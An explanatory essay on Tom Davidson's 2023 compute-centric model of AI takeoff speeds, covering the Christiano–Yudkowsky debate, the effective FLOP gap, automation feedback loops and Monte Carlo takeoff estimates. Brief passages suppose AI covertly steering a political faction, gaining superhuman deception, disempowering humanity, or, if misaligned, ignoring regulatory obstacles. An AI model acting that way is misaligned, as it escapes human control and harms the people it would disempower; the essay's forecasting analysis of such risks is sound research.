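# Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff speeds

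## What did Christiano's continuous-takeoff view claim, and what did it leave unmeasured?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from substantial abilities to transformative ones, and a shorter period means a faster takeoff. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson used an economic simulation to estimate how many years would pass between AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it. His median estimate was about three years. Davidson then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His question came out of an older dispute about whether human-level AI would arrive as a sudden breakthrough or after years of slightly weaker AI that had already changed the world.

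That dispute goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual progress against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI who expected a sharp jump. A decade later the leading gradualist was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), an essay on his blog The Sideways View, set out the version of the gradualist view that people have argued about since. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

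### The slightly worse version

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly less intelligent one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. That earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as its successor. The most powerful AI would therefore appear in a world already in upheaval, and its builders would not go straight from ordinary conditions to a decisive advantage over everyone else.

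The argument depends mostly on the second step. Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect. Christiano thought it would, partly for economic reasons. If a project could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Competitors with large budgets would therefore already have taken the easy wins. In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano attributed the sudden strength of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large lab taking up a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He expected trillions of dollars to have gone into AI before it could take over the world, and said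 he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion over the whole history of the field to $1 trillion in a single year.

Chimpanzees are a difficult case for Christiano's view. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology. If machine intelligence works the same way, AI will be nearly useless until a last small improvement makes it very capable. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing is optimizing it, whereas AI developers will optimize for usefulness at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small change to an ape brain that opened up a huge range of new domains, so such changes exist and AI developers might find one too. Christiano's answer weakens the ape record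 as evidence about engineered systems, but it doesn't show that engineered systems have no such thresholds. He relied on the general history of technology for that claim, and the biggest exception he admitted was nuclear weapons.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano held that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear pile, where the reaction sustains itself only if each neutron produces at least one more on average. A tiny change in that multiplication factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, makes an enormous difference to the pile's behavior. He also complained that Christiano's argument treated "before" as "five years before", when five days would satisfy the premise just as well.

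This last complaint seems right, given Christiano's own example. He imagined AI that doubles the pace of AI research, doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. This progress would be very fast without any jump, so we can't infer from continuity how long the intermediate stages last.

### The doubling test

Christiano made a checkable prediction that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At the 3 to 4% annual growth of the 2010s, doubling takes around twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise the one-year doubling could satisfy the prediction by itself, because output also at least doubles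 over any four-year period containing that year, provided the economy is not shrinking.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree on this point. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until a powerful AI killed everyone, with no four-year doubling beforehand. Since that prediction could be confirmed only after everyone was dead, it was little use for settling the argument, and they spent much of their 2021 conversation looking for something they could bet on earlier.

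Christiano called his view "slow takeoff" but explained that slow did not mean late. For a given arrival date of superintelligence, slow takeoff means that AI transforms the world in the years before that date, while fast takeoff leaves those years looking fairly ordinary. Slow takeoff therefore brings more change sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He objected that the date is not fixed, since people who expect gradual progress usually expect superintelligence later, and, seen from 2021, they expect AI's large effects later too. He would draw the slow curve starting to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, and peaking after it.

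In the conversation that followed, Christiano pressed for predictions. He himself predicted that AI would pass through the human range gradually in most fields, with poor coding assistants followed by slightly less poor ones. He thought that once AI output in a field was comparable to human output, one could estimate the time to takeoff from how long AI took to become twice as impactful. He guessed about a year, whereas Yudkowsky's view implied weeks.

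Yudkowsky had a fair point about calendar dates, but "sooner" might hold for those too. Some seven years after *Takeoff speeds* came out, the LessWrong forum post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faste​r* argued that a smooth takeoff should on average be quicker, because weaker AI is already helping to build its successors. In a sharp takeoff, nobody puts AI seriously to work on AI research until near the end. The post also objected that newcomers hear "slow" and assume there is plenty of time. "Continuous" avoids that misreading, since a continuous takeoff can be slow or fast.

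### Trouble with measuring output

World output is an awkward measure of takeoff even if takeoff is gradual. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, another forum post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts very small but grows much faster, it can improve steadily for years without noticeably changing total output, and then come to dominate it.

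A comment under the same post defends Christiano's test arithmetically. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for people and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then starts when AI and human output are equal, at about one unit each, and total output goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of a unit, so the total rose from about one unit to two over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, and the test is narrowly passed. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the test fails, because the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the four years before it contain little besides ordinary growth. AI progress is perfectly smooth in both cases, so the test is tracking how fast AI output grows.

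Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that output may be the wrong thing to track. He says people concerned about AI risk want to know when the point of no return will come, meaning the time at which humanity loses most of its ability to reduce that risk. Some set of AI capabilities will bring about that point after a delay, and some set, perhaps a different one, will speed up the world economy after a delay of its own. Anyone who uses growth as a stand-in for danger therefore has to argue that the capabilities and the delays roughly match.

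Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return might come before growth picks up. The skills needed for politics or war could turn out easier to automate than those needed to run an economy. Replacing workers on a large scale requires AI that is cheaper than they are, whereas a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction from behind the scenes. Faster growth also needs new factories and robots, which take years to build, and rival governments might keep their best systems off the market. He does not claim that any of this is certain, and he allows that the point of no return could equally come years after growth picks up.

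Kokotajlo's historical example is weaker than it looks. European powers ruled much of the Americas and the East Indies by 1700, well before the Industrial Revolution was visible in world output, and he cited this as a case of power shifting ahead of growth. A commenter replied that UK population growth had already risen from 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and that world population growth had roughly doubled. Kokotajlo conceded that the episode supported him less than he had thought, but his general argument does not depend on it. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about the present day, when it can take a day to design a vaccine and years to get permission to sell it.

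These objections all arise because output doesn't distinguish capabilities takeoff, the growth of what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the growth of AI's actual effect on the world. Regulation and slow adoption can hold back impact even while capabilities grow quickly.

### From Bio Anchors to Davidson's question

The best-known attempt to put numbers on AI capabilities was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra used biological comparisons, such as the amount of computing a human brain does, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. That requirement falls as algorithms improve, while the largest training run grows as chips get cheaper and developers spend more. Transformative AI becomes feasible when the largest training run meets the requirement. This method gives a date but not the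 length of the run-up, and it leaves out the feedback that matters most to a theory of takeoff, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Davidson added this feedback and also allowed for higher spending on training and for the use of very large amounts of computing to run the finished systems. With Bio Anchors' assumptions about what it takes to train AGI (artificial general intelligence), these changes brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

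The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* dates the release of Davidson's draft to January 2023. Open Philanthropy published the report on June 27 of that year. Christiano and Yudkowsky were among those who gave him feedback.

Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, for instance as the years between 5% and 30% annual growth, but saw the same drawback as Kokotajlo: AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks kept its effect on GDP small or late. So he counted cognitive tasks instead, meaning any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and much manual work, since a plumber, for example, has to make sense of what he sees before he can fix it. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so automating a widespread, well-paid activity counts for more than automating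 an obscure one. He defines AGI as AI that can perform about 100% of these tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one general system or as many narrow ones working together.

Two further conditions tie the measure to capabilities. AI can "readily" perform a task if organizations would profit from making the necessary changes to their engineering and workflow, and could do so within a year if they prioritized it. AI can "automate" the task if there is also enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone who does it, even if nobody has actually been replaced. Cotra had similarly defined transformative AI by the growth it would cause if people used it wherever it was profitable.

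Davidson's takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. World GDP is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labor, so automating a fifth of that labor is worth around $10 trillion a year. Davidson notes that this is a little high, because many tasks also have a physical part. He put AI in 2023 at under 1%, since even 1% would be worth about $0.5 trillion a year. He calls the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low because one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could be enough to reach it, and 50% was too late a start because AI might already be transforming the world by then. The end point is less arbitrary, because he thinks AI that could replace all human cognitive labor could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to.

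The measure has problems, some of which Davidson lists. It is hard to observe what share of tasks AI could readily automate, and new tasks keep appearing that did not exist in 2020. The measure answers half of Kokotajlo's objection by removing the distortion from slow adoption, but a percentage of all tasks doesn't show which skills AI gains first. Davidson acknowledges that his framework cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception. If those skills arrive early, the point of no return could come before AI can readily automate 20% of tasks.

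## How does Davidson's model turn compute into a takeoff time?

Davidson calculates takeoff time by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much harder it is to train AI that can readily perform every cognitive task than AI that can readily perform 20% of them. The speed is how quickly developers become able to train systems that are harder to train. He measures both in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in a training run with the quality of the algorithms.

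Davidson measures computing in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. He calls the quality of the algorithms "software" and sets it to 1 in 2020. If researchers find a way to train an equally good system with half the operations, software doubles and each FLOP counts as two. This method relies on the large assumption that 2020 algorithms could have trained AGI, given enough computing and a few years for experts to experiment with it. New ideas then only reduce the computing needed to train AGI, so the model can't represent a missing idea that no amount of computing could replace.

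In the best-guess scenario, AGI takes 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms (a one followed by 36 zeros), and AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks takes 1e32. The ratio between the two is the effective FLOP gap. Here it is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs), though Davidson thinks anything from one to eight OOMs is plausible. Developers cross the gap by raising the effective compute of the largest training run:

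effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's growth rates compound continuously, so when quantities multiply, their growth rates add. At a rate of 230% a year, a quantity grows tenfold, or by one order of magnitude (OOM), each year, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3.

### Crossing the gap without help from AI

The simplest version of the calculation assumes that AI does not contribute to its own development, as if developers kept building better systems but used them only for demonstrations. It also assumes that investors and governments recognize AI's value and are expanding the industry about as fast as they can.

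Spending on the largest training run can grow if the world buys more chips or if a developer uses a larger share of them in one run. Davidson guesses that world spending on chips would double about every three years. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he averages rough ranges based on the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the expansion of munitions output in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He thinks one run could realistically use at most about 10% of the world's computing in a year, for example by using 30% of it for four months. In 2022 the largest publicly known run was three to four orders of magnitude below that limit. He expected training budgets to grow faster than the chip supply, narrowing the gap to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030.

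Davidson models hardware and software progress with a semi-endogenous growth model, economists' standard tool for research that gets harder as it goes on. Each time the total research done so far doubles, hardware or software efficiency doubles r times. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, cumulative research spending grew by about 5.4% a year and FLOP per dollar by 28%, so r is about 5.2. At that rate, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the one before.

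The evidence on software is thinner. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, halved every 16 months, while research input in computer vision grew by about 20% a year. Those figures imply an r of about 2.5. Davidson lowered this to 1.25, following Cotra's argument that researchers get quick feedback on ImageNet and would be less efficient at improving a kind of system nobody has built. At 1.25, each doubling of software takes about 74% more research than the last.

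Putting these returns together with guesses about future spending gives the following rates.

| Component | Growth rate | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | 72%, until it reaches the ceiling | 0.31 |
| World spending on chips | 22% | 0.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | about 25% at first, then rising | 0.11 |
| Software | 31% | 0.13 |

(Davidson's summary also describes the rising share as a tripling every year, but a rate of 72% is only about a doubling, and his totals fit the doubling.)

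Hardware progress speeds up late because it depends on cumulative spending on chip research, which includes decades of spending at a slower pace. Davidson expects annual spending to grow by 17% a year, but the growth rate of cumulative spending passes 10% only after about eight years. FLOP per dollar therefore starts at its old pace of doubling every three years. It would double in about nine or ten months if cumulative spending also grew by 17% a year, but most of the acceleration comes too late to help much.

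Together, the four components add about 0.65 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, close to Davidson's rounded 0.7. Once the share of chips reaches its ceiling, the other three components add a little over 0.3 OOMs a year, rising to around 0.4 as chip research speeds up. If the rising share covers one OOM of the four-OOM gap, the remaining three OOMs take about eight years at 0.4 a year. The share takes about three years to rise tenfold, but the other components grow at the same time, so its rise doesn't add to the eight years. Under Cotra's growth assumptions in Bio Anchors, the same four OOMs would have taken 11 to 15 years.

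The rising share matters far more if the gap is small. A gap of two orders of magnitude would take two or three years to cross, with half of it covered by moving existing chips into one run. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson imagines one large company buying most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and training a system with 100 times more compute than any before it. Developers could rule out this kind of takeoff by scaling up early, while AI is still weak, because they would have no room left to scale once AI was more capable. He doesn't recommend this, since early scaling could also bring AGI forward by years.

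### What partial automation adds

By the time AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, some of it will be working on chips and algorithms. To estimate how much this helps, Davidson uses a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which calculates total output from the output of many tasks. More of one task can only partly make up for less of another, and a parameter called ρ (rho) sets how much.

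Suppose that people do every task at first, and that the output of each task is 1. AI then takes over a share x of the tasks. If a is the output of each automated task and h the output of each task people still do, total output is

Y = [x·a^ρ + (1 − x)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If AI takes over half the tasks, the workers who used to do them move to the other half, so h rises to 2. If AI only matches those workers, a is also 2 and total output doubles. In general, automating a fraction x of tasks in this way multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). Developers can also run many more copies of the AI, which raises a. Because ρ is negative, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as a grows, and output approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by between two and eight.

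The ceiling is hard to reach. With half the tasks automated, ten units of output on each automated task give a total output of about 3.8, and a hundred units give only about 6.1, because the remaining human tasks limit the total. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, while automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64, so automating the last tasks raises output much more than automating the first.

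The same formula applies to research, with research done per year in place of output. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the forum post that launched the draft, Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. Both figures are near the bottom of the range the formula allows, so they don't require AI to do a huge amount of work on the automated tasks. The gains are also short-term, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

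Early on, people's growing investment still matters more than AI's own work. A simpler version of the model, the Cobb–Douglas case in which ρ is zero, shows roughly when this changes. In this case, AI's contribution to the growth of research input is the share of tasks it has automated multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows by 100% a year and human software research grows by 25% a year, AI's contribution matches that 25% once it has automated a quarter of the tasks. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson suggests that about 35% of tasks is more realistic after allowing for bottlenecks.

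Equipment limits the gains as well. The full model assigns a fixed share of tasks to machines and buildings, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is computing power for experiments. The model measures this in physical FLOP, so better algorithms don't relieve the shortage.

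### One step of the simulation

These effects feed into one another, and Davidson found no simple formula for the total. He therefore simulates them in the Full Takeoff Model, which repeats the same calculation for each small step of time:

1. It multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts that figure into the share of tasks AI can perform. In the best-guess scenario 1e32 FLOP corresponds to 20% and 1e36 to 100%, and the model fills in the values between them.
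3. It checks whether there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone doing those tasks. There usually is. On Davidson's best guesses the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained the first.
4. It divides the available labor, equipment and effective compute among goods and services, hardware research, and software research. As *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out, each of these has its own CES function.
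5. It uses the results to update GDP, software, FLOP per dollar and the training budget, and then starts again.

The second step has the weakest basis. Davidson has some evidence for the requirements at 20% and 100%, but in the *Takeoff speeds report* he calls his method for filling in the requirements at other percentages "pretty hacky". Those requirements determine how early AI starts to help with research.

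Extra effective compute strengthens the feedback loop in two ways. It makes the largest training run bigger, so AI can do more tasks, and it lets developers run more copies of AI on the tasks it can already do. Better algorithms work immediately on existing chips, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first. Economic growth has a weaker feedback effect. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster.

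Whether the software loop can keep accelerating by itself depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose 1,000 AGIs do all the software research on a fixed stock of chips and take a year to double the cumulative total. If r is 1.25, software becomes about 2.4 times as efficient, so the same chips can run about 2,400 AGIs. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work, which 2,400 AGIs finish in about ten months. If r is 0.8, the lowest value Davidson considers, the chips can run only about 1,700 AGIs and the next doubling takes 14 months. The loop accelerates only if r is above 1, before allowing for the computing that experiments need. Davidson's best guess is only slightly above 1, and he expects r to fall over time.

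Spending speeds up at what Davidson calls wake-up, when investors and governments recognize AI's potential. In the best-guess scenario, this happens once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. Growth in the labor and equipment used for hardware research then jumps from about 4% a year to 17%, and growth in the software workforce rises from 20% to 25%. The largest training run takes up a rising share of the world's chips, and much more computing goes to AI that does research. Davidson chose the threshold and growth rates himself instead of deriving them from what companies would expect to earn, so the surge in investment is an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

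He also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. When AI can readily automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already have automated 40% of those in AI research, so progress is faster from the start of takeoff. In his simulations, AI automation cuts the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

### Trying other inputs

The research group Epoch AI coded the simulation and built a public website for it, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In the site's playground, users can load a preset such as the best-guess scenario, change any input, and see new graphs and tables. Another page presents the equations interactively. The site also has ready-made reports, including a Monte Carlo analysis that runs the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. A second Monte Carlo analysis assumes AGI needs much less computing.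 According to the notes to the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, another report compares nine scenarios side by side, combining slow, best-guess and fast settings with short, medium and long timelines to AGI.

The parameter-importance report moves one input at a time from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value, holding the others fixed. The compute needed to train AGI affects takeoff speed the most, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the penalty for having more researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. Epoch AI calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis", and it misses cases where two inputs matter mainly in combination. For example, a small effective FLOP gap produces an especially fast takeoff when the share of chips used in one training run can also rise a lot.

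In Davidson's model, raising the software returns from 1.25 to 2.5, the value the ImageNet figures imply, brings AGI forward by about three years and shortens takeoff. Widening the gap between the computing needed for useful AI and for AGI, while holding the AGI requirement fixed, lengthens takeoff but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI then needs less computing and starts speeding up research earlier.

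When the draft came out, Daniel Kokotajlo used the playground to test his own forecast. Almost two years earlier, he had written a story about how he expected the next five years of AI to go, based on a median estimate that AGI would require 3e29 FLOP. He put that figure into the best-guess scenario in place of 1e36. He also raised the software returns to 2.5 and cut the gap from four orders of magnitude to two, marking both changes as optional. In the resulting run, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028, about when he had expected.

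The smaller gap was almost unavoidable. If AGI takes 3e29 effective FLOP, a gap of four orders of magnitude would mean that AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 3e25, about ten times the largest publicly known run of mid-2022. Davidson doubted that even 1e27 would be enough. The agreement with Kokotajlo's story is weak evidence for its dates, because Kokotajlo chose inputs to match his beliefs when he wrote it. It does show that those beliefs were roughly consistent with one another, and that someone can accept the whole structure of Davidson's model and still expect AGI more than a decade earlier than Davidson did.

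## How long does takeoff last in the model, and how does that revise Christiano's view?

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about five years. Without any help from AI, it would last about 12. The 12-year figure is longer than the simple calculation's eight years because the full simulation adds complications that slow developers down. New chip designs take time to reach production, each year's chips only add to an existing stock, and researchers working in parallel duplicate some work.

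The five-year figure uses a single value for each input, and Davidson was very unsure of most of those values. For the Monte Carlo analysis, he gave each input a range, with half the probability on either side of his best guess. He also linked some inputs so that, for example, a high requirement for AGI tended to go with a wide effective FLOP gap. Across 10,000 runs, the median takeoff was 2.9 years. A tenth of takeoffs were shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth were longer than 12.5. These figures exclude the runs, at least a tenth of the total, in which AI had not reached full automation by 2100.

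The median is lower than five years partly because Davidson rejected combinations of inputs that contradicted existing evidence. For example, if AGI takes 1e30 FLOP, a gap of eight orders of magnitude would mean that a run of 1e22 FLOP was enough for AI to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, but developers had passed that size long before without AI reaching that level. Davidson redrew the other inputs whenever they implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, and the median takeoff to about four years. Most of the remaining difference comes from allowing that AI research might be much easier to automate than other work.

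That possibility also explains why takeoff looks slower if one counts only tasks in hardware and software research. The median is then 4.3 years, because AI passes the 20% mark in research before it does in the wider economy, so takeoff is measured from an earlier date.

Davidson reran the analysis with a median AGI requirement of about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36. The median takeoff fell to 1.7 years, and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap between the training compute needed for partial automation and for full automation. Takeoff also starts while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can raise that share quickly.

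| Percentile | Main Monte Carlo (years) | AGI requirement near 1e31 (years) | Davidson's own beliefs (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

The last column shows what Davidson believed after adjusting the main results by eye for things the model leaves out. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, mostly because AI might jump across even a wide gap. He also made takeoff about 30% longer, because deploying AI in AI research, moving people to new tasks and gathering training data all take time. The two adjustments roughly cancel at the median but widen the spread, leaving a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He did not account for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution, and he called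 his probabilities "massively in flux". Changing the AGI requirement moves the median far more than his adjustments do.

### Why a slower takeoff can bring AGI sooner

For a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap means that AI starts helping with research earlier. In the best-guess scenario, developers cross four orders of magnitude in five years, or 0.8 a year. Without AI's help, they would cross about a third of an order of magnitude a year. As a crude estimate, if the slower rate holds before takeoff and the faster rate during it, widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to six lets developers cross the extra two in 2.5 years instead of six. Takeoff then lasts 7.5 years instead of five, but AGI arrives three and a half years earlier.

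For the same reason, a very high AGI requirement delays AGI less than one might expect. With a requirement of about 1e36 and a gap of four orders of magnitude, Davidson's model reaches full automation in 2044. Raising the requirement to 1e39 and the gap to six orders of magnitude delays this to 2050. In Bio Anchors, which doesn't include help from earlier AI, the same increase in the requirement moves the date from 2050 to 2062.

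Christiano had argued that slow takeoff brings change sooner, and Yudkowsky had objected that people who expect gradual progress usually expect superintelligence later. Davidson's model partly supports both. For a fixed AGI requirement, slower takeoff means earlier AGI. But nobody knows the requirement, and across the Monte Carlo runs a high requirement tends to make AGI late and takeoff slow. So if AGI comes early, takeoff will probably be fast.

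In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that he could rarely get the model to produce a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming that AGI takes at least 1e38 FLOP. Once AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, investment and automation quickly increase the size of training runs. Anyone who expects decades between AI that valuable and AGI therefore has to think that AGI is extraordinarily hard to train.

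Full automation might arrive before anyone trains AGI, because letting a system think for longer can make up for a smaller training run. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time the world could train one AGI, it could run a great many, so there should be plenty of computing power for longer thinking. Davidson thought this could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and including it in the model brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

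### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson's measure of takeoff ends when AI matches human professionals. He expected superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to arrive less than a year after AGI unless people deliberately slowed down.

Davidson's main reason is that AGI would suddenly make much more labor available for software research. He estimated that software for AI was already doubling about once a year through human effort alone. AGIs would increase the cognitive labor going into it more than tenfold. They also wouldn't need sleep or leisure, and might think much faster than people. He concluded that the first doubling after AGI would take a month or less. He also thought it more likely than not that software progress would then keep accelerating until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude. Chip production might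 also be growing very fast by then, since earlier AI would have spent years helping to design chips and run factories.

The one-month figure is on the optimistic side. It starts from a doubling time of a year, but the model uses a more cautious 2.5 years for the kind of software that trains AGI. At ten times that pace, the first doubling takes three months. The figure also assumes that ten times the labor yields ten times the progress, although experiments need computing power and a large training run can take months. Davidson raised these bottlenecks himself, and added that if AGI needed less than 1e28 FLOP, there might not be enough computing power to run many AGIs when the first one appeared. He still expected superintelligence within a year. With three-month doublings, software would improve about sixteenfold in that time even if the doublings didn't get faster, but the model doesn't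 measure how much improvement superintelligence requires.

### Continuous but steep

Davidson described his conclusion as a reply to Christiano's 2018 writing. He agreed that takeoff will probably be continuous, but concluded that it may still be very fast. He gave only about a 6% chance to a substantial jump around the human range, meaning more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace arriving all at once. In a continuous scenario, he gave takeoff about a 15% chance of lasting less than a year and a 60% chance of lasting less than five.

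Davidson expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and thought it could grow a hundredfold. Without any jump, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes nearly six years to cross at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. A gap of one order of magnitude takes about 17 months at fivefold growth and six months at hundredfold growth.

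The case for a gap as small as one order of magnitude comes from the chimpanzee comparison, which Christiano had tried to set aside because evolution never selected chimpanzees for useful work. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that chimpanzees might be unable to perform 20% of cognitive tasks even if they had been optimized to do so. A human brain has about three times more synapses than a chimpanzee's, and training an AI model three times larger on three times as much data takes roughly ten times as much computing.

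Automating only part of a job is also hard, because its tasks depend on one another and firms usually take decades to reorganize work around a new technology. AI that could take over a fifth of the work without much reorganization might therefore need to be nearly as capable as AI that could take over all of it.

The main weakness of the brain comparison is that it treats intelligence as a single scale. AI can be far better than people at some tasks and still poor at others, so it might reach 20% automation by methods that don't lead to 100%. Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in farming, with machines that were far from able to automate the rest. This was his main reason for leaving a 40% chance of a takeoff longer than five years.

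The history of games also seems to count against a fast takeoff, since AI took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, Go and checkers. Davidson offered several explanations, though he did not think they settled the question. They include lower investment, the lack of AI help with the research, and the much narrower range of ability among professional players than among people in general. The last matters most here, because his measure concerns people who are paid for their work.

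### Christiano's test on Davidson's numbers

Christiano's test for slow takeoff required a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. The *Takeoff speeds report* restates this using the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then eight, then two, then one, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson counts ratios of 4 or more as fast takeoff and 2 or less as slow.

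Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling would take about half as long as the last, a ratio of about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. He gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8, but also thought it plausible that every ratio would stay below 2.

History is closer to Christiano's guess. In the data Davidson used, which start in 5000 BC, no doubling time was more than 2.7 times as long as the next. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913, which include the Industrial Revolution, had ratios from 2 to 2.7. A ratio above 4 may have occurred around the agricultural revolution, before the data begin.

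The Monte Carlo results also allow a direct check of the four-year test. Davidson gives these median doubling times for world output:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time (years) | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.43 |

Suppose the doubling time shrinks at a constant percentage rate between each date and the next, and keeps shrinking at the latest rate in the final year. The first year in which output doubles then begins about 1.8 years before full automation. Output grows by about 84% in the four years before that, short of the 100% the test requires. To double by the time that year begins, output would have needed a little over five years.

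Christiano's criterion therefore fails narrowly, but these figures are weak evidence. Davidson calculated the percentiles separately, so the medians come from different runs and need not describe any one simulated history. The model also assumes that firms deploy AI without delay, which he said strongly suggested that its growth rates were too high. Adding delays could support or weaken Christiano's view. Output would meet his criterion more easily if delays stretched growth out evenly, but growth would arrive late and suddenly if they held back weak AI more than strong AI.

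### When the economy lags behind

Davidson expected AI's economic impact to lag behind its capabilities if AI did what its developers intended. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to being able to automate all of them, but about ten years to go from actually automating 20% to more than 95%. Computers and the internet took decades to affect growth noticeably. Workers and organizations that stand to lose from AI will try to block it, and people will hesitate to hand important decisions to AI even when they have good evidence that it is safe.

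He was not confident about this. A developer might prefer to use its best AI to build better AI, and offer it to the rest of the economy only once that was no longer worthwhile. By then the AI might be superhuman and able to help its owners get past regulatory obstacles. Much of the economic effect could therefore come suddenly. Misaligned AI could ignore the obstacles.

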